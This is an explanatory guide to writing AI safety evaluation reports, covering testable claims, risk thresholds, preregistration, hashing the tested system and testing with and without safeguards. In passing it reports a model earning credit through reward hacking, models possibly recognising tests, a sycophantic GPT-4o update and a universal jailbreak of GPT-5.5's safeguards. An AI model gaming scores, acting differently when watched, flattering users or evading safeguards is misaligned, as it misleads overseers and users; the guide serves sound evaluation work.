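# Writing an AI safety evaluation report: evidence, verdicts, accepted risk and rollback conditions

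## What an evaluation report decides and who relies on it

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of how an AI system behaves, or what it can do, where a wrong response could cause harm. Developers run these tests before releasing a system, and government institutes and independent research groups run them too. An evaluation report covers one round of testing. The testers record what they wanted to show, which system they tested, how hard they tried to make it fail, and what happened. Other people, most of whom did not see the tests, then use the report to decide whether the system is safe enough to release.

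*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, separates tests from the analysis that follows them. Working out what can be concluded from a result is harder than running the test, which has become fairly routine, and most of a good report is devoted to that analysis.

### From a test item to a score

The simplest evaluation has four steps. A tester writes a test item, such as a prompt asking an assistant to draft an email that impersonates a bank. The assistant produces an output, which may be the email, a refusal or something in between. A judge, either a person or another AI model, uses a written rule to decide whether the output counts as a failure. The tester then combines these decisions into a score, such as the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer.

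Tests of dangerous capabilities follow the same steps, except that the judge decides whether the model completed a task. The task might be to break into a practice computer network, and the score is the share of such tasks the model completes. A model may do very well on such a test and still be released in a product that blocks nearly every attempt to misuse the skill, so a reader has to know whether the testers measured the model's skill or the product's success at blocking misuse.

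According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the practice of giving a model a prompt and judging its answer dates from a time when evaluators treated models as chatbots. Current models also work as agents that use tools, keep track of information over many steps and recover from their own mistakes. To test an agent, evaluators need a harness, the software that supplies the model with prompts, tools, memory and retries. A model may finish a long task with a harness that retries failed actions but never finish it with a simpler harness. The score therefore measures the model and the harness together.

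Judging can change a score just as much. OpenAI gives the example of METR, a research group that estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete, measured by the time a person would need for it. METR first estimated roughly 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, meaning the model earned credit through a shortcut in the task or the scoring. When METR discounted those successes, its estimate from the same outputs fell to about 6 hours.

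### From a score to a release decision

To base a decision on a score, readers need a threshold, which is a failure rate or capability level, fixed in advance, that separates acceptable from unacceptable. Several large developers publish their thresholds in documents called frontier safety frameworks. As the Frontier Model Forum describes these frameworks, a developer names capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without safeguards, meaning filters, monitors and other protections placed around the model. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon. Testers check whether a new model has any of these capabilities. If it does, the developer must add safeguards, and under some frameworks must then assess the risk again with them in place.

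The label the public sees can leave out much of the detail behind a score. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines the persuasion tests that OpenAI reported for GPT-4o. OpenAI set its thresholds beforehand and compared the model's persuasiveness with that of human writers and speakers. The voice results were low risk, but the text results "marginally" crossed from low into medium, and the headline on the scorecard was "Medium". OpenAI disclosed these details, but Samadi points out that people pass on a category more readily than its qualification. He also warns that when testers leave safeguards on, readers may credit the model with safety that comes from the filters around it, and so misjudge any product that uses the model without them.

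People make the deployment decision. At OpenAI, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group receives one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group assesses the residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards and testing) and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject that recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. These steps may change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework.

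Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a risk assessment and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally hear of the decision afterwards. But they must approve it if the company's case depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose much of the risk.

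In both companies, then, the people who make the final decision also have a commercial interest in the release. That is a strong reason to write the report for readers outside the company as well.

### The documents that carry the results

Evaluation results reach these readers through four main kinds of document. They overlap, and people often confuse them.

A system card describes one model, or a few closely related ones, at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is typical and reports the company's pre-deployment evaluations area by area. Part of its reasoning relies on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk (roughly, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions). Anthropic found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and had no new concerning alignment properties. This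 argument depends on the earlier assessment being sound, so a careful reader has to check that one too.

Anthropic has committed to publishing a company-wide risk report every three to six months, independently of any particular release. Each report covers all the company's publicly deployed models, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has reported on before. Unlike a table of test results, it also explains whether and why the company believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. Risk reports and system cards depend on each other. In a later system card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk to "low rather than very low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had increased its uncertainty, and it referred readers to its August 2026 risk report for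 details.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) requires developers who sign it to send a model report to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models. In the report, the developer must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see what the testers were counting. The public may get only a summary of the report.

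*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett, Koessler and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. The practice comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The context is an essential part of the definition. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses an older wording from those industries, which requires the case to hold "for a given application in a given operating environment", and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also ties the argument to a particular training or deployment context. A sound case for an assistant that answers questions about train times would be very little evidence that the same model is safe with access to customers' bank accounts.

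| Document | When it appears | Main readers | What they decide from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | With a model's release | Customers, researchers, journalists | Whether to rely on this model, and what to test further |
| Company-wide risk report | Every three to six months at Anthropic | Company leadership, board, staff, outside reviewers | Whether the risk from the company's models as a whole is justified |
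| Model report | By the time a model enters the EU market, with short delays in some cases | EU AI Office | Whether the developer is meeting its obligations |
| Safety case | Before a decision that depends on the system being safe | Company leadership or a regulator | Whether the argument holds for this use |

All four are based on the evaluation report. If the report omits the number of attempts or the judge's error rate, anyone using it to write a system card or a safety case cannot recover that information.

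### Three verdicts, and why a clean result may not be a pass

A report can end in one of three verdicts. A pass means the results, given their uncertainty, support the claim that the system stays on the acceptable side of the threshold. A fail means they show that the system is on the wrong side. Insufficient evidence means they support neither conclusion.

The verdict of insufficient evidence is needed even when testers have found nothing wrong, though people tend to resist it in that case. Suppose an assistant gives in to 1 attack in every 100, and a tester tries 20 independent attacks. The chance that the assistant withstands all of them is 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent, and the tester will then truthfully report that no failures occurred. If 10,000 similar attacks follow after release, about 100 of them will succeed. Even an assistant that gives in to 1 attack in 20 would pass the same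 test without a failure more than a third of the time. Observing no failures in 20 attempts is therefore not enough to predict that the assistant will be safe over the next 10,000.

Tests of capability can also be inconclusive, and treating an inconclusive result as a pass can be a mistake. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. After gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even in many well-defended systems and without human direction. The finding meant that the model needed stronger safeguards.

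### An example: the fraud assistant

In an invented example, a company has built an assistant with safeguards meant to stop it from helping anyone commit fraud. Its testers write 600 attack prompts, with 10 variants of each of 60 lines of attack, which they call families. They run all 600 prompts, and the judge flags no response.

A reader cannot tell from the count alone whether this result is a pass. The product team wants to record one, and it may be right, since 600 attempts are many more than 20. But ten variants of one trick may well succeed or fail together, in which case the testers have learned less than the 600 attempts suggest. The judge may also have missed a harmful answer, or real fraudsters might try harder than the testers did. And nobody has yet said what failure rate the company was prepared to accept.

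The rest of the record has to supply what is missing. OpenAI asks evaluators to report the claim, the tasks, the tested system, the budget, the methods they used to draw out the behaviour, and their checks on whether the result is valid. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation and industry department, also calls for statistical uncertainty and conflicts of interest. Add the decision and what follows from it, and a complete report has these fields:

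- Claim: what the system will or will not do, for which users and in which uses.
- Threshold: the failure rate or capability level that the company fixed before testing.
- Target: the exact system tested, meaning model, settings, instructions, tools and safeguards together.
- Target digest: a short fingerprint computed from the target's files and settings, which changes if any of them changes.
- Harness: the software that ran the test, with its version.
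- Task distribution: the mix of tasks or requests from which the testers drew their items.
- Coverage gaps: uses, languages, tools or threats inside the claim's scope that nobody tested.
- Attacker budget: the attempts, time, money, skill and access allowed to the simulated attacker.
- Elicitation: the effort made to draw out the strongest behaviour the target can show.
- Positive control: the result of running the same test on a system known to have the fault.
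- Evaluation awareness: any sign that the model recognised the test and changed its behaviour.
- Trials: the number of independent units of testing, and the repetitions of each.
- Result and upper bound: the failures counted, and the highest failure rate still compatible with them at 95 per cent confidence.
- Judge: who or what decided which outputs were failures, and the share of truly harmful outputs it flags.
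- Verdict: pass, fail or insufficient evidence, with the reason.
- Residual risk: what could still go wrong, and the name of the person who accepted it.
- Rollback conditions: measurable events, fixed in advance, that oblige the company to withdraw or restrict the release.
- Publication and review: what the authors withheld, what interests they have, and who checked their work.

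## Stating the claim and the threshold before testing

The fraud assistant's testers have nothing to compare their clean result with, because the company never decided what would be good enough. A company can avoid this by writing down, before the run, a claim about the system and the threshold at which the claim fails.

### Writing a claim that a test can refute

No test result could refute a product team's claim that "our assistant is safe against fraud." If a tester persuaded the assistant to write a fake email from a bank, the team could reply that the trick was unusual, the email was unconvincing, or nobody had promised perfection. A testable claim rules out those replies by specifying six points in advance.

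| Part of the claim | What the vague version leaves open | What the testable version fixes |
|---|---|---|
| System | Which version, and with which filters | The release version, with its safeguards on |
| Behaviour | What counts as helping | Usable help with tricking someone out of money, under a written judging rule |
| Conditions of use | Where and how people use it | Customer accounts, with every language and tool the product offers |
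| Attacker | Who is trying, and how hard | An outsider with a customer account and a stated budget |
| Rate | How often it may fail | No more than 1 attempt in 200 |
| Confidence | How sure the testers must be | 95 per cent, one-sided |

The team claims that, with its safeguards on, this version of the assistant gives usable help with fraud in no more than 1 in 200 attempts by an outsider with a customer account and the stated budget, at 95 per cent confidence. This claim is specific enough that a tester would know how to disprove it if it were false.

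Many companies already have a usage policy to start from. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends turning each rule for users into a requirement on the safeguards. For example, a rule that users must not carry out cyber attacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. Unlike the rule, the requirement can be tested because it describes something the product does. The institute also advises developers to state which attackers they have in mind and any assumptions.

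A useful description of an attacker is quite specific. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, gives a model example of a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make one of the most tightly regulated pathogens or toxins. This description shows why advice on laboratory technique would matter, since such a group lacks that skill.

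### Three kinds of claim

OpenAI sorts the claims that evaluators make into three kinds, and each needs a different test.

A capability claim is about what a system can do when someone tries hard to get the best out of it. Testers should use the strongest credible setup, with the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would have. They should then report that setup, what it cost, and why it is a fair stand-in for the capability in question. When AISI raised the budget in one cyber test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model processes), performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the top of the range. OpenAI advises describing such a score as a lower bound.

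This makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability. One way to do so is to use a test that is easier than the real task. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, novices score 60 per cent on multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems. A model that scores below 60 per cent very probably lacks expert skill. A higher score is only weak evidence of that skill, so more testing is needed. A capability threshold can therefore support a firm conclusion in only one direction, and the plan should state which.

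A safeguard claim, such as the fraud company's, concerns how well protections withstand attack. Testers need to use the strongest attack that the relevant kind of attacker could credibly mount, and they report the safeguards' configuration, the attack strategy, the harness and the budget. In AISI's tests of GPT-5.5, experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that defeats safeguards across many requests. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that kept the pattern in place across turns. Testing with simple prompts would have shown little about how the safeguards hold up against attackers this skilled. But OpenAI warns that testers with far more resources than any real attacker will exaggerate the danger.

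To test a claim that one system does better than another, testers keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for both. They also use a shared harness, or a small set of harnesses chosen beforehand. When METR expanded its tasks and changed its testing software, it re-evaluated models so that differences in scores would reflect the models rather than the changes in testing.

A system can compare well with another while both are unsafe. If the new fraud assistant fails half as often as the old one, we still need the old one's failure rate to tell whether the new one meets the 1-in-200 limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the same problem across the industry. Developers compare new models with different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and a competitor's model. As these baselines move, total risk can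 grow without anyone noticing.

OpenAI's scheme leaves out propensity claims, which concern what a model tends to do of its own accord, such as deceiving its users. OpenAI says more work is needed on how the harness affects those tests. Anyone making such a claim therefore has to justify the test design without relying on the scheme.

### Setting a threshold from tolerable harm

The fraud company expects about 100,000 attack attempts a year. Its managers, assuming they have the authority to accept such a harm, decide to tolerate at most 500 harmful answers a year. Dividing 500 by 100,000 gives a threshold of 0.5 per cent, which is the 1 in 200 stated in the claim.

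Both the forecast number of attempts and the tolerated number of harmful answers are open to dispute. If fraudsters make 300,000 attempts, the same 0.5% failure rate produces 1,500 harmful answers, so the report should give the forecast and the tolerated number along with the percentage. Harmful answers also differ in the losses they cause. Most might cause none while one empties a pensioner's savings account, so a more careful company would start from the money lost and work back to the number of answers.

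Older industries set limits in this way. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. In the UK nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Few regulators seem to have calculated such figures from costs and benefits. Most copied them from another industry or country, and some looked at the risks people already accept, such as driving.

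AI developers mostly set capability thresholds instead, often without attaching a probability of harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked that framework down because it gave no figure for how likely such harm may be.

Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A developer first decides how much risk is tolerable, then maps the ways a capability could lead to harm, and finally looks for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit unless safeguards were added. That level becomes the threshold in the test.

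A company should allow for error whichever method it uses. The EU's Code of Practice requires a safety margin to cover weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people evade. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave this margin out. The fraud company should record whether its 0.5 per cent already includes one.

### Setting the strength of evidence from costs

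A second method starts from the costs of the two possible mistakes, and it determines how strong the evidence must be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the rule from a comparison of expected costs. Releasing the system is the better choice when

P(unsafe, given the results) × cost of a wrong release ≤ P(safe, given the results) × cost of a needless delay.

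Let L be the cost of a wrong release divided by the cost of a needless delay. Rearranging the inequality gives a limit on the odds that the system is unsafe, meaning the probability that it is unsafe divided by the probability that it is safe:

odds of "unsafe" after the test ≤ 1/L.

By Bayes' rule, the odds after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by an evidence factor. This factor is the probability of getting these results from an unsafe system, divided by the probability of getting them from a safe one. Substituting gives

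evidence factor ≤ 1/(L × prior odds).

Suppose a wrong release would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the company starts from even odds that the system is unsafe (prior odds of 1). The factor must then be 1/(100 × 1), or 0.01, so the results have to be at least 100 times less likely from an unsafe system than from a safe one. Results that just meet this threshold lower the probability of "unsafe" from 50 per cent to just under 1 per cent. To apply the rule, a company must also define "safe" and "unsafe" as failure rates, which determine how many trials it needs.

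By this rule, the conventional standard of 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below the threshold can be too weak. An assistant that fails at exactly the threshold rate has a 5 per cent chance of producing a clean run just long enough to meet that standard. A perfect assistant would always produce one, so even compared with a perfect assistant, the factor is 0.05. From even odds, that is enough only if L is 20 or less, so a company that sets L at 100 needs more than 95 per cent confidence.

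The rule's weak point is the prior. A product team that puts the odds of "unsafe" at 1 to 100 before testing gets a factor of 1, so under the rule it may release the system without any evidence. Someone outside the team should set the prior, or the company should start from even odds.

### Registering the plan before the run

Before the first trial, the company should put the claim, the threshold, the sample plan and the stopping rule into a dated document that it cannot quietly change. The sample plan sets how many trials the testers will run and how they will choose them, and the stopping rule determines when they will stop.

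Without such a document, a team can adjust the standard to fit the result, often in good faith. If the judge had flagged 6 of the 600 responses (1 per cent), the fraud company might have concluded that 1,000 harmful answers a year were tolerable after all. Or it might have noticed that most of the six came from one family of attacks and decided that the claim was never meant to cover those attacks. Either change could be defensible, but a reader could not tell whether the team would have made it after a clean run. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight.

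A loose stopping rule can do as much damage. If an assistant gives in to 1 attempt in 100, twice the company's limit, a run of 100 independent attempts has a 37 per cent chance of finding no failure. If the testers can start again after every bad run, blaming a faulty prompt or a wrongly set filter, and report the best of five, their chance of getting a clean run rises to 90 per cent.

Scoring leaves room for the same problem. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which tested how the software around a model affects its measured safety, showed that the choice of scoring method could create an apparent effect or reverse it. The researchers registered 29 such choices in advance, a practice they describe as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

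Medicine adopted trial registration after drug companies hid evidence that their drugs had side effects or did not work. In most countries, regulators must now approve a clinical trial's plan before the trial begins. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell et al., 2026) proposes a similar protocol for AI evaluations and reports that registration in other fields tends to reduce false positives. Under this protocol, evaluators may depart from the plan if they record and justify the change.

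That flexibility matters because good attackers improvise, and nobody can list their prompts in advance. Testers can still register the budget, the judging rule and when they will stop. They can also keep early experiments separate from the run that counts. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) requires researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried beforehand. Trying fifteen versions is often legitimate, but readers should know. If an AI model will judge the outputs, the researchers also fix its version and instructions in advance, and say what they will do when judges disagree.

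*Located but Not Releasable* (2026) provides a strict example. Before taking any measurements, the researchers stored a digital fingerprint of a file containing their thresholds, test sets, statistics and the exact wording of the claim they would make for each outcome. When all three first-stage criteria failed, they kept the thresholds unchanged and used the failures to design the next stage. They made the fingerprint with MD5, an old method that a determined cheat can defeat by preparing two files with the same fingerprint. A company with a product to sell should use a stronger method, such as SHA-256, and give a copy of the fingerprint to someone outside the company who can confirm the date.

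Registration does not prevent a company from choosing a lax threshold. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that under the EU's code, developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Because they must decide beforehand, they cannot loosen the limit just before a release.

### When the threshold is a guess

The fraud company can check its forecast against a year of real attempts, but nobody can do this for an AI-assisted pandemic. The main objection to thresholds for rare catastrophes is that they are guesses presented as numbers. Koessler and colleagues accept much of this objection. There are few past incidents to learn from, so estimates depend on modelling and expert judgement. A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Other industries offer little guidance, since their limits on the probability of an accident that kills 1,000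 people range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year.

They reply that a company accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a system, whether or not it writes the figure down, and that outsiders can only criticise a figure they can see. For now they would use the number to help set capability thresholds, with a wider margin where the harm is irreversible, but would not let it decide the matter alone. To make low estimates harder to engineer, they suggest having a different assessor evaluate each step towards a biological attack, such as acquiring or releasing the agent.

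Kaur's calculations may supply a better reply by showing that even a rough threshold can rule out a planned test. Suppose testers can run 100,000 independent trials and want to distinguish an unsafe failure rate from one half as high. If the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a run with no failures cannot halve the odds that the system is unsafe. Experts who disagree over whether the limit should be 1 in a million or 1 in 100 million can therefore agree that a fixed set of prompts will not settle the question and that the company needs another kind of evidence. The argument fails if their guesses range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, because the test is adequate for the first rate but useless for the second. In that case, the company should plan for the stricter figure or make a narrower claim.

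## Recording what was tested and what was left out

The fraud company's claim covers one version of its assistant, in every language and with every tool the product offers. Anyone relying on the 600 clean results therefore needs to know whether customers still use that version, and which languages and tools the testers never tried.

### Why a model's name is not enough

A version of ordinary software is a fixed set of files, but the provider of a hosted AI model puts the service together when a request arrives, as *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out. The provider combines the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) with a system prompt (its standing instructions), filters, settings and hardware, and can change any of these without changing the model's name. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually eager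 to agree with its users. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days, but the model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied.

Providers also offer dated names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, as fixed versions. Ristea and Mavroudis tested how fixed they are by using a code that OpenAI returned with each answer to identify the configuration behind it. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 of these codes from six model names, using the same prompt, settings and account each time. The most stable name, a dated version from May 2024, returned 37 different codes, and its most common code came with only 18.8 per cent of answers. The undated gpt-4.1 returned 223 different codes.

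OpenAI does not document exactly what the codes mean, and many of the differences may be harmless. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) looked for changes in the models' behaviour instead. It checked 189 endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve models) every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. The provider with the highest rate averaged about two changes per endpoint per year. Real changes thus seem much rarer than changes of code, but common enough that a months-old test result may not describe the model now being served.

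### Computing the target digest

A company that holds the files itself can identify the target exactly with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that share one. A tiny change to a file gives a completely different string. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

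The target consists of many files and settings, so the company computes the digest in steps:

1. List everything that can affect the target's answers.
2. Write the settings into a text file in a fixed order.
3. Hash each file, and put its name and hash on one line of a list called a manifest.
4. Hash the manifest. The result is the target digest.

If someone later adds a comma to the system prompt, that file's hash changes, and so do the manifest and its digest. The digest shows only that something has changed, so the company should also keep the manifest, which it can compare with a later one to find out what changed. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes such a manifest for model files. The format from OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, adds a digital signature over the whole list so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.

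The second step is easy to get wrong, because two files with the same settings in a different order have different hashes. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for measuring AI systems that businesses use, avoids this by sorting the names of its test tasks before hashing the set. It also leaves the creation time out of the hashed plan, so the same plan gives the same hash on any day.

For the fraud assistant, the manifest would cover these items:

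| Item | What the company hashes |
|---|---|
| Weights | Every weight file, and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens |
| System prompt | The exact text, with any template that adds to it |
| Sampling settings | How randomly the model picks each word, how long it may answer and how much it may reason |
| Tools | The version of each tool, its description and its permissions |
| Safeguards | The version of each filter, its cut-off score and what happens when it blocks an answer |
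| Harness | The code that gives the assistant its memory, tools and retries |

The filter's cut-off deserves particular attention because it may be a single number in a settings file, and an engineer who raises it to reduce complaints about refusals might not think of the change as a new version.

Only part of the harness belongs in the target digest. The company includes the code that manages the assistant's memory and tools, because that code also runs in the product. The script that feeds in the 600 attack prompts runs only during the test, so its hash goes in the report's harness field instead. If the digest covered the script, the released product's digest could never match the tested one's.

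These checks have caught real mistakes. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), a study of how models develop during training, required every saved stage of a model to have a different hash. One public model, Pythia-2.8B, failed the check because files with different labels held identical weights. Without the check, the study would have compared a model with itself and found no development. *SILICA* (2026), which tests how well models work out the rules of unfamiliar languages, stops a run if the model, code or settings change partway through. It tested one model as a compressed copy with less precise weights, and it limits those results to that copy. *Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark of what models know and what they guess, hashed its test questions, prompts and grading code before scoring anything, then accepted a file of answers only if it matched the hashed questions.

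The digest identifies a system but does not show that the system is safe. Two runs with the same digest can still give different answers, because models usually generate text partly at random. The digest also does not prove that the company tested the files it hashed, so the harness should compute the digest from the running system, once before the first trial and again after the last.

### When an evaluator sees only an interface

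An outside evaluator who sends prompts over the internet has no files to hash, so they should record the provider, the endpoint, the exact model name, the region and type of account, the times of the first and last requests, and every setting sent. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, also recommends recording full logs and the exact version of the evaluator's own code. If the provider does not reveal a setting, the record should show that it is unknown. *IBIB*, for example, marks such settings as provider defaults instead of guessing their values.

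Providers sometimes serve a degraded copy of a model, for example one that is heavily compressed or uses a faulty template. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to run a few test items first and compare the scores with published ones.

The evaluator also has to know whether the model changed during the test or afterwards. Chauvin and colleagues designed a cheap check for this. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log probabilities of the model's most likely tokens. These values vary slightly between requests, so they repeat the request several times and average the results. Later they repeat the process and measure how far the averages have moved. To test whether chance could explain the difference, they pool the two batches, split them at random many times, and count how often a random split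 gives a difference at least as large.

In trials on five small open models, this check could detect changes as small as one step of further training. Running it every hour at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about 14 cents a year. But only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answers. It searches for prompts on which the model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers, because a very small change to the model can then change which one it gives. The researchers tried it on 131 endpoints.

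Both methods detect change but do not identify its cause. As *API-TAIL* (2026) notes, honest providers also alter a model's outputs through undocumented choices, such as default system prompts and repetition penalties. Finding no change is not conclusive either. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a provider who knows the evaluator's prompts could tune a new version to answer them exactly as the old one did.

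They consider attestation the stronger solution. The provider runs the model inside secure hardware that records which files it loaded and signs each answer, so an outsider can check the configuration without seeing the weights. Attestation requires the provider's cooperation and costly infrastructure, and it doesn't protect against a provider who controls the whole attestation system.

More simply, the fraud company could give its outside evaluator the target digest before the test and publish the digest of the released product. The evaluator could not verify either digest alone, but anyone could see if they differed, and a regulator with access to the files could later catch a false digest.

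### Which later changes void a result

Companies change their products constantly, so repeating 600 trials after every change would be wasteful. The fraud company can sort changes by which answers they could affect. If a change could substantially alter any answer, the old result is void. If it could affect only certain answers, the testers repeat the trials for those answers. If it cannot make any answer more harmful, the result stands.

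| Change after the test | Effect on the result | What the testers do |
|---|---|---|
| The company retrains the model or compresses its weights | Void | Repeat the whole test |
| It rewrites the system prompt or changes the sampling settings | Void | Repeat the whole test |
| It changes how the product breaks up requests before passing them to the model | Void | Repeat the whole test |
| It removes a filter or makes one more lenient | Void with safeguards on; stands with safeguards off | Repeat the test with safeguards on |
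| It gives the assistant a new tool, such as sending email | Partial retest | Run attacks that could use the tool, and a random sample of the others |
| It opens the product to voice or a new language | Partial retest | Test the new area; the result for English text stands |
| It moves the model to new hardware or serving software | Partial retest | Repeat a random sample from every family |
| The testers adopt a new judge or judging rule | Partial retest | Score the saved answers again |
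| The company adds a filter that can only block answers | Neither | Record the new digest |
| It changes its prices or help pages | Neither | Confirm that the digest is the same |

A change in how the product breaks up requests can justify voiding a result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* compared six models answering directly with the same models inside three kinds of software. Two kinds had average effects of less than 2 percentage points. The third, which split each question into parts for several copies of the model, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points on average. Its effect also varied widely between models. On questions testing whether a model flatters its user, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A company therefore cannot cite an average from other models to show that a change to its own product is harmless.

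Changing the judge can greatly change the result, even when the target stays the same. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) scored answers to the prompts from five safety benchmarks, using all five scoring methods on each set. On one set of prompts, the benchmark's own method marked about 97 per cent of answers unsafe, while another marked 12 per cent of the same answers unsafe. Across their 13 models, changing the scoring method generally affected the results more than changing the prompts, although they call this finding suggestive because the sample is small. Testers who have saved the answers can easily score them again.

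Hardware is the hardest case, because moving a model to different hardware could in principle alter any answer. But if every change of code in Ristea and Mavroudis's data voided a result, hardly any hosted model would have a valid one. Repeating a sample of the tests is a fairly weak compromise. If the testers repeat 60 independent prompts, one from each family, and the move has raised the failure rate to 5 per cent, they have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. If it has raised the rate to 1 per cent, twice the company's limit, they will see no failures more than half the time.

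The company should agree on this table before release, because an engineer in a hurry to ship an update is in a poor position to judge whether it needs a new test.

### Testing with and without safeguards

The company's claim is about the assistant with its safeguards on, so the 600 trials used them. The company should also run the same prompts with the filters off and report both results, because the main result of zero failures doesn't show how much the company is relying on its filters. If the model refuses all 600 prompts on its own, the filters had nothing to stop and the trials provide no evidence about them. If it helps with 300, the filters must have stopped all 300, and a fraudster who gets around them will have a model that helps about half the time.

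*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should always publish results from tests both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards show how much harm could follow if attackers defeat the safeguards or steal the weights, and tests with safeguards show how well they work. A model that seems safe only because it lacks a dangerous skill may have weak safeguards that nobody notices until a more capable version inherits them.

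They illustrated this with four older models. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both correctly answered 70 to 75 per cent of a set of questions on hazardous chemistry. When the researchers turned the questions into realistic requests for help with a chemical weapon, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15 per cent. A test of knowledge alone would have made the two models look about equally dangerous. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with questions mild enough not to trigger refusals, whereas a developer can test those versions directly.

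The report should also explain what "without safeguards" means. The testers may have switched off the filters around the model, or used a version that has not learned to refuse. If only the filters are off, the model may still refuse, and a refusal can be mistaken for inability. Bowen and colleagues criticised Anthropic for reporting results from "low-refusal" versions of Claude without clearly defining the term. Each configuration needs its own digest and its own line in the results, because averaging the two would give a result for a system that nobody uses.

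### Describing the task distribution

The report should describe the larger mix of requests from which the 600 prompts were sampled, starting with where the prompts came from. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish real user logs, prompts written by researchers, prompts generated by a language model and prompts collected from the public. They ask for evidence that artificial prompts resemble real ones.

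ISED recommends reporting when the test items were created, their languages and writing style, the kinds of task, and whether the set is public. The date matters because correct answers change (ISED's example is who is prime minister of Canada) and because developers may have trained newer models on older public tests. In fraud tests, it also matters because particular tricks become more or less common over time.

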